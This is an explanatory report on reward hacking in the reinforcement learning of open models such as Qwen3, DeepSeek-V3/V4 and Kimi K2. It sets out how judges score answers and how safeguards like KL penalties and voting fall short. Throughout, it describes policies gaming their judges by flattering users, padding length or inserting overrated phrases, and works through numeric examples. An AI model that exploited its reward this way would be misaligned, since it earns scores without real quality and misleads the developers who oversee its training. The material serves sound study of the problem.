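# Reward-model exploitation in the general-domain reinforcement learning of open frontier models

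## How a model scores open-ended answers in training, and how its errors can be exploited

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure rates it, and the training algorithm makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers of large language models (programs that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) use reinforcement learning after an initial phase in which the model learns to predict text. For some tasks, such as arithmetic or code that must pass tests, a program can check the answer. No such check exists for many others, such as writing a short story or giving advice about a dispute with a landlord, so developers have another model, or sometimes the same model, score the answers. Reward-model exploitation is a rise in the score that comes from the scoring model's mistakes rather than from better answers. It is one form of reward hacking, the general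 term for high reward that a model reaches in a way its designers did not want.

This report covers open-weight models near the frontier of capability, such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their developers' technical reports describe reward design in more detail than most closed developers do. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives the number of preference pairs used to train its reward model for helpfulness (66,000). These reports are the developers' own accounts, and outsiders cannot check them by rerunning the training from the weights alone.

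### From a prompt to an update

In each training step, the algorithm has the model being trained, called the policy, answer a prompt several times. The answers differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for the group of answers from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Training repeats this process with new prompts for thousands of steps.

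*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the version of this procedure that recurs throughout the literature, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For an answer i with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token of the answer receives that same value. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that cost by using the group's own average as the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question; for *DeepSeek-R1* the developers sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so 512 answers per step. A clipping rule limits how far any single update can move the policy.

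The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the advantage in GRPO depends entirely on how an answer's score compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. If a judge scores every answer two points too high, the error does no harm because the algorithm subtracts the average, but the same error on only some of the answers changes what the policy learns.

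For mathematics and code, developers can mostly avoid using a judge, meaning any model whose assessment of an answer becomes the reward. They use a rule-based reward instead, which a program computes by comparing the policy's final answer, given in a marked box, with the known solution, or by running the submitted code through a test suite. Policies can game these rules too (code can pass a weak set of tests without solving the problem), but tone and confidence don't affect an exact-match check. Open-ended tasks have no comparable check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) attributes the difficulty to the need for nuanced judgments on several criteria at once, whereas mathematics needs only a binary verdict. For example, a program can count the words in a condolence letter but can't tell whether the letter would console anyone. The general-domain stage of reinforcement learning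 (RL), which covers writing, advice and everyday chat, therefore depends on a judge.

### Kinds of judge

The oldest common kind is the scalar reward model, a language model with its output layer altered to produce a single number and no reasons. It learns from preference data. Someone, or another model, marks which of two answers to a prompt is better, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The usual statistical assumption behind this, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a gap in scores into a probability of preference:

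P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

so that a two-point gap means that i should win about 88% of the time. Only differences between scores carry meaning here, which *DeepSeekMath* gives as a reason why such models suit GRPO. Their known weakness is superficial cues. Gunjal and colleagues note a tendency to overfit response length, formatting quirks and the biases of the annotators.

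A generative reward model writes out an assessment in text before it gives a score or a ranking. In the barest arrangement, a developer shows a general-purpose language model the prompt and the answer and asks for a rating from 1 to 10. Developers can also give the judge more to go on. One option is a reference answer, by an expert or a stronger model, for comparison. Another is a rubric, a written list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, with labels from "Essential" down to "Optional", plus "Pitfall" for common errors to avoid. They then tried two ways of getting a reward out of the list. The explicit way has the judge mark each criterion as met or not and takes a weighted average:

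reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

with a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. The implicit way shows the judge the whole list and asks for one overall rating.

In pairwise ranking, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. The developer can turn these verdicts into rewards, for instance by using the share of comparisons each answer wins. The judge does not have to decide what a score of 7 means, but ranking introduces a bias towards the answer in one position, either first or second. DeepSeek's developers randomised the order for this reason when they built preference data. These designs overlap a good deal in practice. A generative judge may have both a rubric and a reference answer, and it may rank answers or rate them. It may also be the policy itself or a copy of it, which is known as self-judging.

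Extra guidance seems to help. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each type of reward. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the implicit rubric beat the bare 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and that evaluation, so some of the gain may have come from the policy learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because that multiple-choice science test has fixed answers.

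### Exploitation as growth of a bias term

A simple decomposition shows where the trouble comes from. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score combines true quality, bias and noise. True quality is how well the answer does the task. Bias is the effect of the judge's systematic preferences for features other than quality, such as flattery, certain words, a certain layout, or an answer's praise of itself. Noise is the random remainder. It affects good and bad answers alike and tends to average out over many prompts, so it mostly slows learning. Bias depends on features of the text that the policy can reproduce consistently, and exploitation is the growth of bias's contribution to the score during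 training.

Wang and colleagues use a stricter criterion, counting a run as reward hacking only when average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. Under the broader definition, a run in which quality rises by one point and bias by two also contains exploitation, even though the model's users get some benefit. The difference matters when reading developers' reports, because a model can improve on every benchmark and still have learned to exploit its judge's errors.

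Suppose the policy gives four answers to one prompt, and the second and fourth open by praising the user. The judge adds two points to any answer that opens this way.

| Answer | True quality | Opens with praise | Judge's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | no | 7 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | yes | 8 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 6 | no | 6 | 0 | −1 |
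| 4 | 5 | yes | 7 | −1 | 0 |

True quality averages 6 and the judge's scores average 7. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, about 0.71 in both cases, which enlarges the advantages without changing their signs.) Training therefore neither reinforces the best answer nor penalizes the worst. The second and third answers are equally good, but training makes the second more likely and the third less likely because only the second opens with a compliment. With a bonus of four points instead of two, the advantages would be −1, +2, −2 and +1, so training would make the best answer less likely and the worst more likely.

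Now suppose that the policy learns to open every answer with praise but doesn't otherwise change. The judge's average score rises from 7 to 8, which looks like progress on a developer's chart, but true quality is still 6. Every answer in a group now gets the same bonus, so the bonus cancels out and no longer pushes the policy towards flattery. The habit persists, though, because any answer that omitted the compliment would score two points below an equally good answer that included it.

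A developer in this position sees only the judge's score, since nobody observes true quality directly. Telling the two cases apart requires a gold judge, a stronger or independent assessor that the developer keeps out of training. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in experiments by planting a known bias in a judge and tracking that bias separately.

### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains for too long against a flawed reward model. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised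 policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They did this with both reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest.

The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked, and then fell.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take answers that the trained policy writes, compare the logarithm of their probability under the trained policy and under the starting one, and average the difference. It is zero when the two are identical. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed

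R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects how fast real quality improves at first and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. In the best-of-n case the peak comes at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could optimise against them for longer. More preference data helped too, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy did not reach its peak noticeably sooner, but they compared only two sizes.

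For the gold score to fall rather than level off, the proxy's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers on which the proxy was trained. Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved random noise can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, quality would keep rising by half a point for every point gained on the proxy. They give length as an example of an error that grows, having met this problem in other experiments. The longer of the training answers may nearly always be the better one, so the proxy learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps adding words well after they stop helping.

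The gold standard in this work was a model, and the set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers mark as better and what people want. The policies were GPT-3 models, judged by scalar reward models. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves may not hold for policies that can actively manipulate a judge. They thought their own policies were too weak to do this.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models: a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how far a policy can safely move given the amount of data behind its judge. In their account the achievable gain grows roughly as

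√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, further movement risks optimising the judge's errors. The logarithm makes this a discouraging result for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with more labels, since going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 22%. The formula fits their data closely, but they tested it by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model, which is gentler than a full reinforcement-learning run.

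### What a penalty for drift prevents

If the judge's errors grow with distance, an obvious remedy is to charge the policy for distance. Developers commonly do this with a KL penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − λ × (KL divergence from a reference model)

where λ sets the price and the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The hope is to keep the policy among answers like those the judge was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

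The four answers above show the limits of the KL penalty. Half of them already open with praise, so a policy that always opens with praise, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log 2 from the original, about 0.69. Its average score rises by one point, which outweighs the penalty unless λ exceeds about 1.4. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient at 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* at 0.001. Reward scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but both values are far below 1.4. DeepSeek's developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so their penalty measured drift only since the last replacement.

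The drift penalty is much larger for an exploit that the starting model would almost never produce. If the exploit had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, a model that always used it would have a drift of about 20.7, thirty times that of the flattery. With a λ of 0.1, the penalty would be about 2.07, more than the one extra point gained, while the flattery would still raise the net score. A drift penalty should therefore work against bizarre outputs but do much less about fluent habits that the starting model already has.

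Experimental results are mixed and partly fit this expectation. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on school mathematics with a small language model as judge. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the policy filled its answers with surplus brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. By contrast, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, on a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained under a 14-billion-parameter judge. Evaluation with a stronger gold judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. Gao and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion. In their runs, the penalty acted like stopping training sooner and did not improve the gold score at a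 given KL distance, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests this happens because the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether the penalty can be enough depends on how often the judge makes enormous errors. If such errors are very rare (light-tailed) and unrelated to true quality, a policy under a weak enough penalty can reach high true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can collect unlimited reward while barely moving from its starting point and becoming no more useful, because it only needs to produce an extremely overrated answer on rare occasions. The two open reward models examined in the paper looked light-tailed, and a bounded scale such as 1 to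 10 rules out unlimited reward. Neither fact helps much with the flattery example, where the bonus is only two points. The light-tailed result also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this is probably untrue in practice.

The penalty can also undo useful training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case, from experiments with checkable answers, in which training was already making an exploit rarer on its own. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting model's mix of good and bad answers.

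## What the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reports say about their judges

A drift penalty constrains the policy but doesn't correct the judge's errors. Developers can also look for a judge with fewer errors to exploit, and most of what the Qwen and DeepSeek teams have published about safeguards concerns that choice. They write little about drift. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes a KL penalty in its training formula without giving the penalty's weight, and the Qwen team doesn't mention a KL penalty when describing Qwen3's general-domain stage.

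### Qwen3's three rewards

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3, a family of eight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, in 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training that the two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through after pretraining on text prediction. First, the model learns to imitate worked solutions with long reasoning. Second, it is trained by reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with verifiable answers, with a focus on mathematics and code. Third, it learns by imitation to answer either after long reasoning (thinking mode) or directly (non-thinking mode). The fourth stage is general-domain reinforcement learning.

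This last stage covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. A program can easily check some of them, such as whether the policy switches modes when the user's message contains a mode flag. In others, the policy has to call tools over several turns, with feedback from a real environment, or answer from retrieved documents without inventing facts. The open-ended part, called preference alignment, is meant to make the policy more helpful and engaging and improve its writing style.

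The Qwen3 team used three kinds of reward. Rules scored tasks such as instruction following and formatting. For tasks with a reference answer, the team prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, its own previous-generation model, to score the policy's answer against the reference. For a broader range of queries, the team trained a scalar reward model on human preference data to score answers without a reference.

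The Qwen3 report mentions reward hacking only in connection with rule-based rewards. It states that well-designed rules assess correctness with high precision, "preventing issues like reward hacking". It claims that the reference-based judge reduces false negatives. A language model can recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form, which a program that expects a strict format would reject. But exploitation works through false positives, where the judge gives a high score to an answer that doesn't deserve it, and a judge that is more forgiving about form could produce more of them. The report gives no rate for either kind of error.

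The Qwen3 report says that the scalar reward model can handle more kinds of query and makes the policy more engaging and helpful, but it mentions no drawbacks or safeguards. It also doesn't give the model's size, the number of preference pairs used to train it, or whether the team retrained it as the policy changed. Gao and colleagues measured their overoptimisation curves on this kind of judge, and Qwen3's team uses it to score the answers that are hardest to check by other means. The report doesn't state which of the 20-odd tasks use which reward, so a reader can't tell how much of the training depended on the scalar reward model.

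The reference-based judge is far weaker than the policy at some tasks. In the team's evaluations, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 18.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, while Qwen3-32B scored 81.9% in thinking mode when it entered the general-domain stage. A reference answer makes up for much of this gap on questions with one right answer, because the judge only has to compare answers. It helps less with a request for advice, which can have many good answers, because the judge must decide how far a response may depart from the reference. The team doesn't explain who or what wrote the references.

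In the earlier stage that merged Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes, the Qwen team assessed the non-thinking training answers with automatically generated checklists, which are close to a rubric. The Qwen3 report also mentions "customized scoring criteria" for each task in the general-domain stage, but these may or may not have been checklists.

The six smaller Qwen3 models skipped reinforcement learning with these rewards. They learned by distillation from the answers and token probabilities of the two largest models, so no judge scored them directly. They may still have picked up habits that the judges had rewarded in the larger models. Any such habits in Qwen3-8B, for example, would be an indirect effect of the general-domain stage.

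### Qwen3-32B before and after the general-domain stage

The Qwen team tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are some of the results.

| Benchmark | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after merging the modes | Thinking, after general-domain RL | Non-thinking, before general-domain RL | Non-thinking, after general-domain RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (open-ended prompts) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
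| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

The general-domain stage improved tool use the most, and it also improved instruction following considerably. Rules or a real environment can supply much of the reward for both tasks, so these gains are weak evidence about the two model judges.

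Arena-Hard tests open-ended answers more directly, and scores on it rose by more than four points in both modes, but a language model grades it. If that grader gives higher scores for some of the same superficial features as the scalar reward model, the policy can gain on both without writing better answers. The creative-writing test in the team's comparison of the stages measures only how close the text comes to a requested length.

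In thinking mode, the model got slightly worse at mathematics and programming. The team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks may have weakened its specialised ability on hard problems. They accepted the loss in exchange for versatility.

Reward-model exploitation could also produce such a fall. If the scalar reward model prefers answers that sound confident, the policy might learn to double-check its work less often, which would raise its scores from the judge but lower its accuracy on contest problems. The table is consistent with this explanation, but it is also consistent with the team's conjecture being right and no judge having made an exploitable error.

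Explanations of this kind are hard to assess because the fall is small and much of it came early. AIME accuracy fell by 2.4 points in total, 1.9 of them when the team merged the thinking and non-thinking modes, which involved no reinforcement learning. The remaining half a point may be chance, since the team averaged 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, and that average can have a standard error of up to about 0.9 points. The LiveCodeBench score fell by 2.7 points, and 1.5 of those were lost during the general-domain stage. Both scores rose slightly in non-thinking mode, so if a judge did damage the policy's mathematics and programming, it did so only in thinking mode.

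A flat or rising score on contest mathematics wouldn't have shown that the judges weren't exploited either, because a policy can learn to flatter users without getting worse at mathematics. Detecting exploitation would require comparing the judge's scores over the course of training with a gold judge's scores on the same open-ended prompts, and the Qwen team publishes neither set of scores.

### What changed with Qwen3-VL

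The Qwen team's November 2025 technical report on Qwen3-VL, a successor that also takes images and video, lists two kinds of reward instead of three. It no longer lists the scalar reward model, which scored answers without a reference. The first kind uses rules, which the team again credits with countering reward hacking, now described as a model exploiting ambiguities in a learned reward function. For the second, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3 scores each answer against a reference on several aspects of quality.

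In principle, this removes the Qwen3 judge most exposed to exploitation. But the general-domain stage still includes subjective queries, and the team doesn't explain what serves as their "ground-truth" reference. The team again claims that the judge's advantage is avoiding false negatives.

The team also used learned reward models from the Qwen2.5-VL series to filter the answers for supervised fine-tuning, scoring them for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. Keeping the answers that a reward model scores highly is a mild form of optimisation against it, much like the best-of-n selection in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. It can pass on the reward model's preferences before any reinforcement learning starts.

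To target bad behaviour directly, the team also collected prompts that tend to provoke language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting errors, and applied frequent penalties. These faults are too rare in ordinary training for general reinforcement learning to correct efficiently. The method should work for any fault that developers have already noticed and can describe, but they would have no such prompts for an exploit that nobody has noticed.

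### DeepSeek-V3's trained judge and its votes on its own answers

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, some months before Qwen3. The company checked the model's answers with rules wherever it could, as in mathematics and code, because this kind of checking is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

A reward model handles the remaining questions. When a question has a known free-form answer, the model checks whether the policy's answer matches it. For questions without a known answer, such as creative writing prompts, it receives only the question and the policy's answer. The developers trained the reward model from DeepSeek-V3's supervised fine-tuned checkpoints, so it has the same origin as the policy it scores and may share some of its weaknesses.

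To guard against reward hacking, the DeepSeek team includes in its preference data both the reward and the chain of reasoning that leads to it, which they say helps reduce the risk "in specific tasks". That is more than the Qwen team offers for its scalar model. Presumably the judge learns to write an assessment before it gives a score, and has to point to something in the answer that justifies the score, although the developers don't say this. A judge that must give reasons may be harder to exploit with length alone, but it can still write persuasive reasons for a wrong score, particularly if the policy's answer supplies them.

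The DeepSeek-V3 report doesn't identify the specific tasks or compare the judge with one trained without reasoning. It also omits the number of preference pairs and whether people or models produced them. DeepSeek's developers later reported that a policy had exploited a reward model during work on DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek-V3 itself served as a second judge for open-ended questions. The developers followed constitutional AI, a method in which a model assesses answers against written principles (the constitution), and used the result of several votes by DeepSeek-V3 as feedback. They could steer the policy towards particular principles by adding them to the constitution. They report "notable alignment effects" and much better results in subjective evaluations, but they don't publish the constitution or a comparison with a model trained without this feedback. It is also unclear which open-ended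 prompts each judge scored.

DeepSeek-V3's published scores on two open-ended benchmarks are well above those of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.5. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 70.0%, against 50.5%, and its Arena-Hard score was 85.5, against 76.2. The AlpacaEval figure is corrected for judges' well-known preference for longer answers. However, GPT-4-Turbo graded both benchmarks, so other preferences that language models share could still inflate the scores. DeepSeek-V3 also differed from its predecessor in architecture, size and training data, so nobody can tell from these scores how much the self-judging contributed.

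### RewardBench and its limits

DeepSeek's developers report one direct measurement of DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, its score on RewardBench. Each RewardBench prompt has two answers, one known to be better, and a judge scores a point for picking that one. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0% with a single judgment and 89.6% with a majority vote over six judgments. The best GPT-4o version in the comparison scored 86.7%, and the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet version scored 88.7%.

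| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one vote | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, six votes | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |

When DeepSeek-V3 was prompted to act as a judge on RewardBench, voting removed about a fifth of its errors. Accuracy improved most in reasoning, improved less in hard chat and safety, and didn't change in ordinary chat. The developers don't report a RewardBench score for the separate reward model that they trained from DeepSeek-V3 checkpoints.

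They conclude that voting makes the feedback more effective and robust. Voting helps against random error, but it can't correct a preference the judge has every time. Suppose a judge compares the same two answers six times, each vote is independent, and a coin toss settles any tie. If the judge picks the worse answer 20% of the time, the vote picks it only about 6% of the time. If the judge picks the worse answer 80% of the time because it favors some feature of that answer, the vote picks it about 94% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' decomposition, voting reduces noise but leaves bias intact, or even makes its effect more consistent.

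A larger problem is that a policy in training searches for answers that this judge overrates, while RewardBench uses a fixed set of pairs that were not chosen that way.

For example, a judge might rank every pair correctly except when exactly one of the two answers contains a certain reassuring phrase, in which case it picks the answer with the phrase. If the phrase is unrelated to quality and appears in 1% of answers, this flaw would affect about 2% of pairs, and the judge would still be right by luck in half of those. Its accuracy on fixed pairs would be 99%, more than nine points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3 with six votes.

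Suppose a policy trains against this judge. Within a group of answers, those with the phrase always score higher than those without it, so each update makes the phrase more common. If every update raised the odds of the phrase by 5%, more than half of the policy's answers would contain it after 95 updates. (The reinforcement learning on checkable problems for Qwen3-235B-A22B took 170 updates.) About half of all pairs drawn from the policy would then have the phrase in only one answer, and the judge's accuracy across all pairs would fall to roughly 75%. Accuracy would return to 100% once every answer contained the phrase, but the phrase would remain. A test of the judge on a fixed set of pairs would miss all of this, whether it was run before or after training.

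GRPO compares answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and these will often be nearly equal in quality. A judge's bias that is too small to change the ranking of a good answer and a bad one can then decide which answer the training reinforces. RewardBench records only which answer the judge preferred, while GRPO also uses the size of the gap between scores.

RewardBench is still useful, because a judge that fails on easy pairs will give a policy poor guidance from the first step. DeepSeek-V3 scored 79.8% on hard chat, so it misjudged about one in five of those pairs even before any policy had been trained against it. A high score is a reason to consider a model as a judge, but it is weak evidence of how long the judge would remain reliable in training.

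### Judges that write their own principles

DeepSeek-V3's votes relied on principles its developers supplied. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (April 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained to write its own. The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, teaches a generative reward model to write principles, use them to critique the answers, and then give a score. The judge does this several times in parallel, and the results are combined by voting. Adding a second reward model, the meta reward model, improves on plain voting.

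The researchers built the judge on Gemma-2-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Google. They found that drawing more samples from it could improve performance more than using a larger judge, in a comparison that included models of up to 671 billion parameters. Because each sample can start from different principles, the votes may vary more than if the judge answered the same question repeatedly. The judge might assess factual accuracy in one sample and tone in another. This variation makes voting more likely to cancel errors that depend on which principles the judge wrote, but voting would not remove a bias that affects every critique, such as a preference for confident prose.

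### DeepSeek-V4 trains the policy to judge

DeepSeek moved further in the same direction with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a preview series made up of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The developers still use rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but for other tasks they replaced conventional scalar reward models with rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model.

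In this design the policy judges its own answers, and the developers apply reinforcement learning to its judging as well as its writing. DeepSeek-V3 also voted on its own answers, but its developers don't describe training it to vote better. The DeepSeek-V4 team expects the model's reasoning ability to carry over into its assessments, "resulting in highly robust scoring". The team adds that this approach needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, whereas a scalar reward model would need a great many.

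The passage supports "highly robust" only with an argument about mechanism. It reports no accuracy figure for the judge, no comparison with a scalar reward model, and no test in which anyone tried to fool the judge. A model that reasons better plausibly also judges better on average. But robustness depends on how well it judges the answers that a policy finds after a long search, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

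Neither this passage nor the account of how the team assembled the final model mentions reward hacking. The developers cite the cost of annotation and the benefit of reasoning as their reasons for abandoning scalar reward models. They may well have had exploitation in mind too, but they don't say so.

The most important detail missing from the published description is how the judge is rewarded for judging well. If it is rewarded for agreeing with the human annotations, its reliability depends on whether they cover the kinds of answer the policy later learns to write. If its reward is tied less closely to the annotations, the judge could become more lenient as training goes on. Changes in the judge also make the reward curve hard to interpret, because a score of 8 late in training may not mean what it meant at the start. However, a judge that keeps learning could catch an exploit that a fixed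 judge would keep rewarding. The description doesn't show whether the judge became more lenient or better at catching exploits.

The developers report good results on writing, the kind of task this judge is meant to score. In their own pairwise evaluation of everyday Chinese writing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 62.7% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34.1%. In creative writing, it won 77.5% of comparisons on quality. Claude Opus 4.5 beat it on the most demanding prompts, 52.0% to 45.9%. These results make it unlikely that exploitation ruined the model's writing, but they can't show how much of the reward came from the judge's errors, since a policy can exploit its judge and improve at the same time.

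The final DeepSeek-V4 models never trained on the judge's scores directly. The team first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with its own rewards. It then distilled more than ten of them into a single model by minimising

loss = sum over specialists i of w_i × KL(final model ‖ specialist i)

where w_i is the weight of specialist i. The final model writes an answer, the relevant specialist supplies its own probabilities for each token, and training pulls the two sets of probabilities together. This replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the previous version entirely.

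Unlike a drift penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version, the KL divergence here draws the final model away from that version and towards the specialists, including any habits they acquired from their judges. If a specialist had learned to open every answer with praise, the final model would learn to do so too. But distillation doesn't reward the final model for finding new errors in a judge, so this last step should copy existing exploits without making them worse.

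### The designs compared

The table lists what the two companies have disclosed about each model judge. They also trained all four models with rule-based rewards where a program could check the answer.

| Model | Judge | Who trains it | Stated safeguard | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a reference answer | Qwen team, as an earlier release | None against exploitation; the reference is there to reduce false negatives | Source of the references; error rates |
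| Qwen3 | Scalar reward model, no reference | Qwen team, on human preferences | None | Size, amount of data, share of tasks, any retraining |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3 with a reference answer | Qwen team, as earlier releases | Penalties for known faults, on prompts that provoke them | What counts as a reference for subjective queries |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reward model from the policy's own fine-tuned checkpoints | DeepSeek, on preferences with reasoning | Reasoning in the preference data, "in specific tasks" | Which tasks; size of the effect; source of the preferences |
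| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 itself, voting under a constitution | DeepSeek; no separate training described | Voting | The constitution; the effect on the policy |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy itself, guided by rubrics | DeepSeek, by reinforcement learning alongside the policy | Reasoning during assessment, said to make scoring robust | What rewards good judging; any test of robustness |

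## How Kimi K2 and its successors judge their own answers

Before DeepSeek-V4, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already trained a large open model, Kimi K2, using the model's own scores for its writing. K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, call this method a self-critique rubric reward and use it for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. They also publish their main rubrics, whereas DeepSeek's developers did not publish the constitution behind DeepSeek-V3's votes. Outsiders can therefore look for mistakes in the K2 judge's instructions, though they can't see its verdicts.

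### From preference data to a reward

During reinforcement learning, K2 writes answers as the actor and compares them as the critic. The developers had already trained it to compare answers during supervised fine-tuning, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data to make it "a competent judge". They don't say how much data they used or who decided the preferences.

Other judges had already shaped the starting policy. An earlier Moonshot model, K1.5, and several in-house specialist models wrote candidate answers for the rest of the fine-tuning data, and language models or people filtered the answers for quality. For tool use, a model judge checked each simulated session against a rubric, and the developers kept only the sessions that passed. They describe this as large-scale rejection sampling, which is close to the best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues studied.

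During reinforcement learning, the actor answers each general prompt several times. The critic ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs, using three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in an assistant. The prescriptive rubrics "aim to eliminate reward hacking". Moonshot's data team wrote the third set by hand for particular kinds of instruction.

Bai and colleagues don't explain how a ranking becomes a number. The obvious choice, the share of comparisons that an answer wins, would magnify small biases. For example, four of eight equally good answers might contain a phrase that the critic slightly prefers. If the critic always picks the answer with the phrase when only one has it, and otherwise picks at random, an answer with the phrase wins 79% of its comparisons on average and an answer without it wins 21%. The gap would be just as wide if the preference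 were tiny, because a ranking records only which answer won. If a judge instead rated each answer from 0 to 10 and added a tenth of a point for the phrase, the two groups would differ by only 1% of the scale.

Ranking also offers some protection. Like a 1-to-10 scale, it rules out the unlimited rewards in Kwa and colleagues' proof.

For each answer, the training algorithm then tries to make the following quantity small:

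(r − r̄ − τ × log(π_new / π_old))²

Here r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward for all the answers to that prompt. π_new and π_old are the answer's probabilities under the policy in training and under the previous policy, and τ is a positive constant. The quantity is zero when log(π_new/π_old) equals (r − r̄)/τ. An answer whose reward exceeds the average by τ should therefore become about 2.7 times as likely, and a larger τ means smaller steps. τ restrains how far the policy moves in each step but not how far it moves in total, because π_old comes from the previous policy rather than the starting one.

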